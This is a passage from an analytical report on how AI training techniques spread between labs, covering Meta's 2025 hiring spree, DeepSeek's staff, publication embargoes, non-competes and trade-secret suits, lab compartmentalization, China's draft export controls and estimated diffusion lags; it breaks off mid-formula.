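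Thinking Machines is a weaker example. Despite its many OpenAI veterans, the company took about 17 months after its public launch in February 2025 to release its first large open-weight model. Attention residuals, one of the few techniques in its later models with a traceable origin, came from Moonshot's published work, not from OpenAI.

### Meta's hiring spree

New companies get money and chips along with researchers, which makes it hard to tell how much the researchers' knowledge contributed. Meta is closer to a test of this, because it was already training large models when it suddenly hired many researchers from competitors.

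Meta's Llama 4 models flopped in April 2025. That June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and made Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). Wang and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, then offered researchers at other labs pay packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars. Keenable counts 13 arrivals at Meta from other frontier labs in June alone.

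Many recruits had worked on what Meta lacked. In his memo to staff about the new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, Zuckerberg named Trapit Bansal and Hongyu Ren, who had helped build OpenAI's reasoning models. Jack Rae came from Google, where he had led technical work on pretraining Gemini, and Joel Pobar came from Anthropic, where he had worked on running trained models efficiently.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (7 April 2026) noted that the result of the spree was still unknown. The next day Meta released Muse Spark, its first reasoning model. In *Muse Spark* (2026), the independent testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 52 points on its Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18, and only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored higher than Muse Spark. Independent scores matter here because Meta had admitted using special, unreleased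 versions of Llama 4 to get better benchmark results.

Meta released several more models that year. The scores below come from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1*, *Muse Spark 1.2* and *Muse Spark 1.3* (all 2026) and, for October, from Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026).

| 2026 | Meta's model | Score | Best competitor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | Claude Fable 5: 60 | 9 |
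| August | Muse Spark 1.2 | 54 | Claude Opus 5: 61 | 7 |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3, limited preview | 62 | Claude Fable 5.1: 66 | 4 |
| October | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | 2 |

Artificial Analysis keeps changing the index, so only scores in the same row are comparable. The first Muse Spark's score dropped from 52 to 43 on a later version of the index, eight points below GPT-5.4. Even the gaps between models may have narrowed partly because the tests changed. But Meta clearly went from far behind to near the top in about a year and a half.

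The timing fits the idea that the recruits brought crucial knowledge. Meta says it rebuilt its training methods from the ground up in the nine months before Muse Spark, so the work began just as they arrived. But their contribution was smaller than the jump from 18 to 52 suggests. Muse Spark can reason before answering, while Llama 4 Maverick answered immediately, and DeepSeek had published a way to train reasoning models in January 2025. Meta's existing staff could probably have built a reasoning model too, though they hadn't done so by the time the recruits arrived.

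The main rival explanation is computing power. Meta has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to data centres, and Epoch AI considers compute the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier. But Meta was already one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips when it trained Llama 4, so chips alone had not been enough. Meta also describes Muse Spark as small and says its new methods need less than a tenth as much compute as Llama 4 Maverick to reach the same level. If that is right, better techniques explain much of the improvement. But nobody outside Meta has confirmed the figure, and some of those techniques may have come from a year of papers by other labs. Labs also find better techniques by running experiments, and a larger budget pays for more of them.

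Compute probably explains more of the later progress. Meta trained the Muse Wonder models at Prometheus, a data centre that uses about a gigawatt of power. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) attributes Muse Wonder Full's better performance on unfamiliar tasks to a larger and stronger pretrained model. The recruits may deserve a good share of the credit for making Meta competitive again in April, but rather less for bringing it close to first place in October.

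Unlike Meta, some other labs got close to the frontier in 2026 without hiring dozens of people from the labs already there. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57, three points more than Muse Spark 1.2. In September, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 scored 60, one point below Meta's best publicly available model. Both companies have far less computing power than Meta. They may have had help from American models instead, since Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training on Claude's outputs.

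Meta also lost several of its expensive recruits within months, some of them to OpenAI. A researcher who stays so briefly may pass on a method but can hardly teach a team how to think about the next problem.

When a researcher changes labs, the new employer can gain a technique without the old one losing it, because the old lab keeps its code, its records and most of its staff. In August 2026, Google's best released model trailed those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and at least one Chinese lab, Artificial Analysis told Fortune (2026). But on 28 October, after the summer's departures, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Artificial Analysis index (Artificial Analysis, 2026), though the people who left may have already finished their part of the work on it.

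### DeepSeek's home-trained staff

DeepSeek's R1 reached o1's level about four months after OpenAI previewed o1, and there is no sign that anyone on the DeepSeek team had worked on o1. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, to look up the careers of the 223 people credited in DeepSeek's first five papers. They found affiliations for 201, of whom 111 (55%) had only ever studied or worked at Chinese institutions and 49 (24%) had been at an American one at some point.

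Even these 49 are weak evidence of a link to an American frontier lab. They had been at 65 different American institutions, many of them universities, with no more than three at any one institution. 31 of them had spent only one year of their careers in the United States. Someone might learn a lot about machine learning in a year at a university in Texas, but not how OpenAI trained o1.

The figures are also inexact. OpenAlex has to tell apart authors who share a name, and it seems to have made mistakes. It has probably confused DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, with a namesake. The study shows him moving repeatedly between China and the United States, but he is known for studying in Hangzhou and then running a hedge fund there. OpenAlex also places some authors at a children's hospital in Boston and a pharmaceutical company. Errors like these tend to add foreign affiliations, so the real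 share of people with purely Chinese careers may be higher. On the other hand, the list isn't limited to researchers. For DeepSeek-V3, it includes about 30 people who labelled data and 17 who worked on business and legal compliance.

A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution covers two more papers, up to DeepSeek-V4, and 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had purely Chinese careers, almost the same share as before. Only ten of the 31 people who contributed to all seven papers had such careers. DeepSeek's core researchers were apparently more likely than the rest to have spent time abroad, unless the catalogue has more errors or gaps for them.

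That core had also been working together since at least January 2024. Zegart and Johnston use citation counts to argue that DeepSeek's researchers were more experienced than the press assumed. Their comparison with OpenAI is a bit generous, because it sets a median of 501 citations for DeepSeek's core team against 338 for everyone credited on OpenAI's o1 system card. The median for all of DeepSeek's authors was only 249. Citations are also a poor measure of whether someone can train a large model. The stronger evidence is that the same people had already trained several large models before R1.

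So a lab doesn't need recruits from the company it wants to match, at least if it has good engineers and the general approach is known. Epoch AI gives an example from biology, where a small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months, despite limited public information. Recruits might still have made DeepSeek faster. Someone from OpenAI could have told it in September 2024 what o1's training involved, so it wouldn't have needed to test the approaches OpenAI had rejected.

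### What a recruit brings

A recruit can bring a specific technique, general skill, or knowledge of which approaches failed. These differ in value to the new employer, and some are much easier for outsiders to observe than others.

Specific techniques are the easiest to trace, if the researcher's new employer publishes enough. Muon's odd coefficients made it possible to follow the optimizer from Keller Jordan's code to DeepSeek-V4. But this works best for techniques that were already public. A lab that hires someone for a secret method has no reason to publish it, and well-documented cases of a frontier lab getting such a method from another lab's researcher are hard to find. Meta used to release the weights of its best models, but it withheld those of Muse Spark at launch and has also withheld those of Muse Wonder, so outsiders can't examine the design.

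Published techniques can't be the reason for hiring a star researcher, either, because OpenAI could use the transformer and multi-query attention without hiring Shazeer. But it couldn't learn from public sources how Google had trained its latest Gemini models, which Shazeer had helped lead, or copy Shazeer's judgement about which ideas to try next. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra five months after the move was announced, but no public evidence connects Shazeer to it.

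General skill can be seen only indirectly, in how quickly a team gets results and how good those results are. Mistral's first model is a good example because the company was so new and the design so conventional. At a large lab, one person's skill is nearly impossible to separate from that of colleagues and from the available computing power. A recruit with general skill may also invent new techniques without bringing any from the old employer.

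Knowledge of what failed is very hard to see from outside a lab, because its main effect is that certain experiments never happen. But it can save a lot of time. Suppose a lab has eight equally promising methods, only one of them works, and each takes two weeks to test. If the lab tests them in random order, it will need 4.5 tests on average, or nine weeks. If a recruit knows that five of them failed elsewhere, the lab has only three left to try, which takes two tests on average, or four weeks. That recruit saves the lab five weeks on average, compared with seven for a recruit who knows which method works.

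The savings in computing can also be large, since labs spend most of their compute on experiments, according to Epoch AI. MiniMax and Zhipu AI can partly copy from labs ahead of them, but they still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, so they evidently have to find out a lot for themselves.

But a recruit's memory of what failed at their old lab can mislead the new one. An idea may have failed only because of the old lab's code, and if the new lab drops the idea too, it may never find out that the code was the problem.

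## Can labs stop techniques from leaving?

Labs try to keep techniques from competitors by publishing less, restricting employees who leave, limiting what each employee knows and keeping some code private. These measures can delay a competitor, but each covers only one or two of the ways techniques spread, and none prevents another lab from having the same idea.

### Publishing less

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Nolan writes that the lab had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, so that competitors would not benefit from them. One researcher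 quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) said they could not imagine the lab "putting out the transformer papers for general use now".

DeepMind replied that it was still committed to publishing and was updating its policies so its teams could keep contributing to outside research. According to Joshua Berkowitz's *Shifting Tides*, a blog post about the report, the company also said it still published hundreds of papers a year. That doesn't contradict the Financial Times, since a lab can publish hundreds of papers and hold back the few that would help competitors most.

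Delaying a paper can gain a lab less time than the length of the delay, because rivals may learn the technique in other ways. Alibaba's Qwen team was using GRPO about seven months after DeepSeek published its paper. If DeepSeek had held the paper back for six months, Qwen might have taken 13 months from the original publication date. But if Qwen would have started using GRPO within ten months anyway, after getting the idea from a new colleague or its own experiments, the delay would have gained DeepSeek at most three months.

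Some labs go further than an embargo. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, data or training method, citing competition and safety. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published the same month, Anthropic wrote that it generally doesn't publish research that makes models more capable, because it does not want to speed up progress. But DeepSeek and Moonshot were still publishing detailed papers in 2026. A secretive lab therefore keeps its lead on a technique only until a more open lab finds and publishes it.

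Restricting papers may also drive researchers away. Zeki Data, which tracked the decline in DeepMind's net hiring, told Nolan that it coincided with the stricter rules, which may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions. The timing is the only evidence for this, and Nolan's sources at DeepMind gave other reasons, including large cash offers, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they go public. Many of the people who left joined those two companies, neither of which is known for publishing its best training methods, so they were probably not looking for more freedom to publish. But if Zeki is even partly right, the policy causes some researchers to leave and take their unpublished techniques with them.

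### Non-competes, garden leave and trade secrets

An employer has three main legal ways to limit what departing staff do for a competitor. A non-compete clause bars them from working for a competitor for some time after they leave. Garden leave keeps them employed and paid through a long notice period, during which they do no work and may not start another job. Trade-secret law lets them work anywhere but forbids them to take, use or pass on particular confidential information.

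California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and much of Google's and Meta's research are based, has refused to enforce almost all employee non-competes since 1872. A state law in force since 2024 extends this to contracts that employees signed elsewhere. The Federal Trade Commission adopted a general federal ban in April 2024, but a court in Texas struck it down that August, before it took effect. The commission dropped its appeal in September 2025, which left the matter mostly to the states.

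British courts enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than necessary. In November 2025 the government published a working paper on options for reform, from a limit on length to a complete ban. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, which is based in London, was paying some of its staff in Britain not to work for competitors for up to a year. A Google researcher in London could therefore have to wait a year to join OpenAI, while a colleague in California could join immediately.

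A year makes a considerable difference to the value of specific techniques. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, methods that are a year old need

$$2^{12/8}\approx 2.8$$

times as much computing as the newest ones. The new employer may also have found some of the same methods by then. General skill lasts much longer, so garden leave delays its arrival without making it much less useful.

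Non-compete agreements don't stop most people from moving. When Michigan began to enforce them, inventors there became only about 8% less likely to change employers.

Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The act allows competitors to discover the same information independently or work it out from a product. A court cannot use the act to bar someone from taking a job. Any conditions it places on the job must be based on evidence that the person threatens to misuse secrets, not merely on what the person knows.

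In principle, the law can also protect knowledge of what failed. The official comment on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state laws, gives the example of long and expensive research proving that a process will not work. But it would be very hard to show in court that a competitor skipped an experiment because of something a recruit remembered.

### xAI's lawsuits

In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer who had planned to join OpenAI. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses Li of breaching a confidentiality agreement, misappropriating trade secrets, breaking a computer-access law and committing fraud. xAI also alleges that Li admitted taking secrets about its Grok models.

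Within a week, Judge Rita Lin issued a temporary order that barred Li from any role at OpenAI involving generative AI (Reuters' *Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI* (2025)). That excluded most of the jobs an AI engineer might want there, so for a while the order had much the same effect as a non-compete, in a state that doesn't enforce them. OpenAI says that Li never worked there and that it neither has nor wants xAI's secrets (Konduparty, 2026).

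xAI sued OpenAI as well in September 2025, accusing it of poaching employees and encouraging them to bring confidential information. Lin dismissed this suit in February 2026. xAI, she wrote, "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", only to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026)).

xAI tried again with new allegations, and on 15 June Lin dismissed the case without allowing another attempt. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) explains that she considered questions about a candidate's past projects a routine part of hiring, not encouragement to steal. Otherwise, she reasoned, employers could be liable whenever they asked about previous work. xAI had also pointed to a slide presentation by Li that was marked as confidential.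 But it did not even allege that Li had used the slides when applying to OpenAI, as heise's *AI secrets* notes.

Lin ruled only that xAI's allegations, even if true, would not amount to a violation by OpenAI. She did not decide whether Li took anything. xAI's suit against Li and an FBI investigation were both still under way in June 2026.

The ruling leaves companies in a difficult position. A lawyer quoted in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler quoted in Ars Technica article about xAI v. OpenAI lawsuit* says that xAI had to show that OpenAI actually received and used its secrets. Most evidence of use would be in OpenAI's own code and records, which xAI could not search before filing. xAI asked for six months because its case against Li might turn up more evidence, but Lin answered that it should have had its evidence before it sued. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, also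 from Beck Reed Riden, discusses how hard it can be to prove that a competitor's system uses a stolen method, even with access to that system.

Companies have done better when they could point to particular files or information. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for taking confidential documents about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. In April a federal judge in California temporarily barred one AI data company from using information it had allegedly obtained from another while interviewing and hiring one of that company's employees (Mealey's *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (2026)). The injunction was preliminary, so it did not settle whether the allegations were true.

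The largest current dispute concerns consumer devices, not AI techniques. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees, alleging that they had taken secrets about product design and manufacturing. The defendants deny this. In October the judge said he was "highly likely" to bar the use of Apple's information (Claims Journal, *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker*, 2026). OpenAI had also agreed not to use the disputed information while the case continues (Mendes, *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit*, 2026). In November OpenAI countersued, alleging that an employee had joined it for six months and then taken its device plans back to Apple. Apple denies using him to get the plans (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Countersues Apple for Stealing Trade Secrets*, 2026).

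OpenAI says 400 people have joined it from Apple. Apple's lawyer told the court that only a few of them were "bad apples", so even Apple accepts that most changed jobs lawfully. They took their skills with them, which trade-secret law does not prevent.

### Limiting what each employee knows

A lab can also limit what each employee can take away. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider compartmentalization the central principle for protecting techniques. A lab divides its secret methods into compartments and gives employees access only to the ones they need for their work.

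Model weights are easier to protect than techniques because they are large files that a lab can keep on a few well-guarded servers. A technique exists in code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and it may be short enough to explain in a few sentences. Researchers also have to discuss it to improve it. Stolen weights give a competitor one finished model, but a stolen technique can improve every model the competitor trains afterward, if it has the computing power and engineers to use the technique.

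Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of security, each of which includes the measures of the levels below:

| Level | Whom it should usually stop | How the lab separates its techniques |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | It doesn't, but it has ordinary computer security |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Managers share sensitive work only with people who need it |
| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | Formal compartments have access lists, code names and monitoring |
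| 4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Each compartment has its own encryption keys |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | The most sensitive compartments have separate buildings and staff |

The example of Dr Chen, a fictional researcher who chooses training data, shows how the levels differ. Chen wants to know how the efficiency of another team's secret training recipe depends on the data. In a lab with no precautions, a colleague posts the whole recipe where dozens of people can see it. At level 2, the other team's leader sends Chen a summary of the relevant part. At level 3, someone with access to the recipe writes a version that reveals none of its methods, and the system logs the transfer. At level 5, Chen does not know who works on the recipe, and the request goes through an administrator who isn't allowed to see its technical content.

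If Chen joins a competitor, the lab loses only a summary. Sharing only summaries works even in California, because it doesn't depend on a contract or a court. But it also gives Chen less to work with. Collins's laser builders often didn't know which features of their own lasers mattered, and whoever writes the summary may similarly leave out a detail that would have changed Chen's decision.

According to the study, the first two levels cost little, and many frontier labs may already have reached them. The third causes noticeable friction. The fourth restricts travel, social media and remote work. The fifth bans secret work from home and includes on-site living quarters. The rule that nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments especially hinders AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

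The experts that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that strong security was expensive and that it was needed against the most capable attackers, but they disagreed about whether it was worth the cost. Only one of the 20 is listed as an expert in AI research, so the study is a better guide to what each security level requires than to how much it would slow research. The study does not estimate that slowdown in months or experiments.

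Outsiders can easily notice some techniques however well a lab guards them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the concept of reasoning models as an example. OpenAI could hide the details of how it trained o1, but not the fact that such training worked. Compartments also do little to stop general skill from leaving with researchers. Senior researchers who direct several teams need to know about more than one compartment, and they are the people competitors most want to hire.

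Labs can use compartments along with stricter procedures for departures and new hires. In *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, the lawyers Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk advise AI companies to recover devices and check access records when employees leave. They also recommend asking recruits to confirm they have brought nothing confidential from their last job. This confirmation protects the old employer's files and gives the new employer a defence in court, but recruits can confirm this truthfully and still remember which experiments failed.

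### Why companies give code away

Companies also release some of their software deliberately, usually because they earn money from something else. Nvidia sells chips, and it releases Megatron Core, which makes them more useful. But Nvidia keeps much of CUDA proprietary, the lower-level software that ties programs to its chips. Meta, which created PyTorch, earns most of its money from advertising. In February 2024 Mark Zuckerberg told investors that open-source software often becomes an industry standard, which makes it easier for Meta to use other people's improvements. He also said that open-sourcing software helps Meta recruit.

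Companies also contribute features to open-source libraries to share the work of maintaining them. Suppose a company adds a private feature to a library that has a new release every week. If an engineer needs half a day to make the feature work with each release, the company spends 26 working days a year on it. If the company contributes the feature to the library, other developers will help keep it working.

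*The Path to Open-Sourcing the DeepSeek Inference Engine* (April 2025) explains why DeepSeek did not release the full engine that runs its models. The company had built the engine on an early version of vLLM and changed it heavily. The code had also become tied to DeepSeek's internal systems, and the company did not have enough people to maintain a public version. It decided to contribute separate components and improvements to existing open-source projects instead.

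Companies usually keep secret whatever would let a competitor repeat their best training run: the mixture of data, the final settings and the record of failed experiments. This is easier to enforce than a ban on talking, since nobody can memorise a large codebase. But a lab can't undo a release, because under the usual permissive licences anyone with a copy may keep using it, even if the company never publishes another version.

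### China's draft export controls

Governments can restrict techniques too. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers running restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through a website or programming interface. It exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and other open-source exports would get a simpler licence. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

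The exemption matters because Chinese labs have publicly released so many techniques. Moonshot's attention residuals, DeepSeek's GRPO and the DeepEP library in Nvidia's software were all public before the proposal, so the controls would not affect them in their published form. The controls could affect a new technique that a Chinese lab wants to share with a foreign partner before publication, such as a model design that vLLM's developers need in order to support the model on the day it is released. Their effect will depend largely on whether officials treat a lab's first release of code as already public or as an export that needs a licence.

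The draft is not yet law, but it may already have some effect. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the ministry publishes a final list.

### Does publishing less make people and code more important?

If labs publish fewer papers, other channels, such as open-source libraries and researchers who change labs, will carry a larger share of the techniques that still spread. Their share could grow even if they carry no more techniques than before, because fewer techniques would spread in total.

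Public code is a poor substitute for papers that labs withhold. A lab that holds back a paper to protect a technique has the same reason to hold back the code. The share of conference papers with public code has also been falling. Libraries depend on papers too, since the developers of a library like TRL can't add a method they have never heard of. Muon spread through public code without a formal paper, but its creator, Keller Jordan, wanted people to use it.

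Hiring a lab's researchers is a better substitute for reading its papers, because they can know things the lab never wrote down. Secrecy probably makes them more valuable to competitors, since hiring one may be the only way to learn a method without reinventing it. This may partly explain the enormous pay packages at Meta, although the company was also paying for skill. But a recruit takes a technique to one employer at a time, while anyone can read a paper. If the frontier labs published nothing, they would still learn from each other's former employees, but most universities and small companies couldn't afford to hire them.

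Publishing less probably slows the spread of techniques overall, and leaves more of the remaining spread to researchers who change labs. The slowdown should be smallest for techniques that several labs are close to finding, and largest for those that depend on expensive experiments few labs can repeat.

DeepMind's embargo could provide better evidence. If the company disclosed when each delayed paper was ready, outsiders could check how often competitors published or released the same technique before the embargo ended. If competitors rarely did, that would suggest the embargo usually gives DeepMind a lead of close to the full six months.

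## How much time do shared code and hiring save?

Many earlier technologies took decades to go from invention to mature use, and AI may do the same. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*. As Prospect describes it, they distinguish between what AI labs invent, the applications that follow, and society's adoption of those applications. They expect AI to take decades to transform most fields, partly because of safety concerns in places like hospitals.

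The reply that AI techniques spread unusually fast, because labs share code and hire each other's researchers, concerns only the first of the three steps. A hospital won't trust a diagnostic program any sooner because its developers trained it with Megatron-LM. The time saved still matters, because copying between labs affects how quickly the best models improve and how many companies can offer one.

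### The lag before open-source code

Competitors were catching up much faster long before large language models existed. In *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, Agarwal and Gort (2001) measured how long 46 major new products were on the American market before competitors entered. The average fell from almost 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products from 1967 to 1986. They attribute most of the drop to knowledge and skills moving more easily between companies, helped by growing markets.

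Competitors usually learn about a technology well before they sell their own version. In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published data from 100 American companies on how fast such information leaked. Competitors generally knew within 12 to 18 months that a company had decided to develop something, and knew within about a year how a new product or process worked in detail. Imitation took longer, though. In an earlier study of 48 new products, Mansfield and colleagues found that competitors had imitated about 60% of the patented ones within four years.

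Mansfield's figure of about a year is a useful baseline because companies in the 1980s already hired each other's engineers, and engineers traded information with friends at competitors. They mostly lacked shared code. They also had no websites where researchers could post a paper the day they finished it, so if AI techniques now spread faster, shared code can't be the only reason.

Publication seems to have helped even then. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to measure how quickly ideas spread between American companies and finds a typical lag of 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These lags are longer than Mansfield's partly because a citation appears only after someone has done new work with the idea.

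### Four lags, stage by stage

The histories of GPT-3, Muon, GRPO and o1 give some idea of how long each stage takes in AI. The first column of figures shows the time before the public announcement, and the others show the time since then.

| | Before the announcement | First similar model or use at another lab | A later one | Support in a shared library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | About 4 months | 7 months (Gopher) | 19 months (OPT-175B) | Already available |
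| Muon | Unknown | Under 5 months (Moonlight) | Over 18 months (DeepSeek-V4) | About a year (PyTorch) |
| GRPO | Unknown | 7 months (Qwen2.5-Math) | 12 months (Tülu) | Just under 12 months (TRL) |
| o1's reasoning training | At least 10 months | 10 weeks (DeepSeek's preview) | 3 months (Google) | Over 4 months (GRPO in TRL) |

The two known figures in the first column measure different things. For GPT-3, Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI could have published its paper four months earlier. For o1, the ten months start in November 2023, when the project already existed as Q*, and include OpenAI's work developing the model. The GPT-3 row also uses the dates when Gopher and OPT-175B finished training, while the other rows mostly use release dates.

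Another lab used Muon and GRPO before a major library included them, so the libraries can't have caused the first adoption. A library can still help later adopters, who often have less experience or less reason to take a risk on a new technique.

All the first lags in the table are shorter than Mansfield's average of one year, even though they include the time competitors needed to build something. But the table covers four famous cases, while Mansfield's average includes ordinary products.

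### Which stages can code or people shorten?

Before a lab announces a technique, outsiders have no code to copy and can learn about it only by hiring or talking to people who know it. Once it is public, managers have to decide whether it is worth trying. A recruit who has seen it work or a competitor's results can help convince them.

Shared code saves the most time at the stage when a team has to write the software. Cottier thinks Meta lost two weeks because some of the code it needed wasn't open. That is nearly a fifth of the 78 days Meta spent on OPT-175B, but only about 2% of the 19 months between GPT-3's publication and the end of Meta's training run. Nobody has estimated how much time Meta saved because Megatron-LM already existed, and it may well be more than two weeks. Shared code probably saves less time today, since AI agents can write much of the software.

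Finding good hyperparameters, the settings that control training, takes computing as well as time. Cottier estimates that publishing all the hyperparameters of a model like GPT-3 saves someone replicating it 8% of the total computing cost, with a 90% interval of 1% to 20%. He estimates that Meta spent about $6 million on computing for OPT-175B, including experiments and failed attempts, so 8% would be roughly $480,000. Papers, code releases and recruits can all supply hyperparameters, but a recruit is often the only source for settings that a lab never published and for details of failed experiments.

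Neither shared code nor hiring shortens the training run. Suppose a lab starts a large pretraining run every six months, each run takes three months, and post-training and testing take another month. On average, a new pretraining technique will appear three months before the next run starts, so it will reach a finished model after about seven months even if the lab has perfect code on the first day. More chips could shorten this delay.

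Techniques that don't need a new pretraining run, such as PagedAttention and o1's reasoning training, skip this wait.

Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced o1's kind of reasoning within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, more than five months after the announcement. If the rumour is true, Anthropic spent most of that time turning the technique into a product, and hiring someone from OpenAI who already knew the technique could have saved it at most about two weeks.

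### How far ahead are a lab's employees?

A recruit's advance knowledge is more valuable the longer it takes to become public. In May 2026, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to estimate that delay in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* He judged that access to a frontier lab's private information would be about as useful to him as knowing now everything he would otherwise know 2.5 months later.

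He gives several reasons for such a small number. Employees see only their own company's secrets, and not all of those. Competition now pushes labs to release models soon after finishing them, whereas OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before its release. Open-weight models are also not far behind closed ones, which suggests that the labs have few decisive secrets. (He notes that the developers of open-weight models probably trained them partly on the outputs of closed models, which could hide how far behind their methods are.)

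Shlegeris says he isn't very sure of the estimate. Staff at AI companies gave him similar answers, but he asked them informally and would like someone to do a proper survey. Individual cases also vary widely around the average. He says that OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months, and that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling rule before DeepMind published it.

The 2.5 months may understate how much a recruit helps a competing lab. Shlegeris was asking which information helps to make AI safe, and for that purpose he ranks new architectures and algorithms last. A competitor would probably rank them near the top. He also compares employees with himself, and because he regularly talks to researchers at the labs and hears rumours, the employees' lead over someone who only reads papers must be longer. But competing labs hear rumours too. One commenter on the post has the impression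 that far more techniques pass between labs than from labs to open-source developers. If so, talk and hiring help a few companies much more than everyone else.

Shlegeris expects the lead to shrink in the near term as labs release models faster. It could grow again if one lab got so far ahead that it no longer felt pressure to release its best models.

### Can copying make up for a lack of chips?

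Copying is especially attractive to labs that can't afford to discover everything themselves. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. In April 2026, Epoch AI analyzed whether such labs could make up the difference by adopting other labs' techniques. Economists call it a spillover when one firm's research helps others that did not pay for it.

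Academics nearly reproduced DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold 2 within seven months, with very little information about it. They knew that it used attention and predicted a protein's structure directly from related sequences, but not its exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. They published their model, RoseTTAFold, on the same day as DeepMind's full paper. On a standard measure of accuracy, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% and AlphaFold 2 about 90%. The missing details may explain some of this gap, but so could differences in computing and experience.

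Epoch AI still doubts that spillovers can offset a tenfold gap in computing power. Spillovers run in both directions, since large labs read open labs' papers and hire their researchers. A small lab that copies a technique also has to train a new model while the leaders keep improving theirs. Economic studies point to useful but limited spillovers. In one that Epoch AI cites, a 10% increase in research spending by companies working on similar technology was associated with a 2% to 3% rise in a firm's market value. That result isn't directly comparable with computing budgets, but it doesn't suggest that spillovers are large enough to make up for having a tenth as many chips.

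The size of the problem is easy to calculate if better methods halve the computing needed for a given performance every eight months, as the estimate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite suggests. A tenfold saving would then take

$$8\times\log_2 10\approx 27\ \text{months}$$

A lab with a tenth of its competitor's computing power would need methods 27 months ahead of the competitor's to build an equally good model. Copying can at best give it methods as good as the competitor's.

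Epoch AI does not rule out small labs competing at the frontier, for instance after another breakthrough as large as reasoning models. It also thinks small labs probably save more computing by training on a stronger model's outputs than by copying techniques. Training on outputs requires neither shared code nor recruits from other labs.

### The biggest advances were in published papers

The eight-month estimate is based on the assumption that methods improve steadily. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that most progress came from two advances, which their inventors published in full. If this is right, shared code and hiring may mainly have sped up minor improvements.

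The researchers measure each advance by how much computing it saves. If a model needs 30 units of computing to reach a certain error with the old method and 10 with the new one, the gain is a factor of three. They first removed individual improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more computing it needed. Most improvements gave gains below a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the switch to the transformer from the LSTM (an older network that reads text one word at a time), gave a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

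They then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million weights, to see whether the gains change with scale. They described the results with the formula

$$L=1.9+A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

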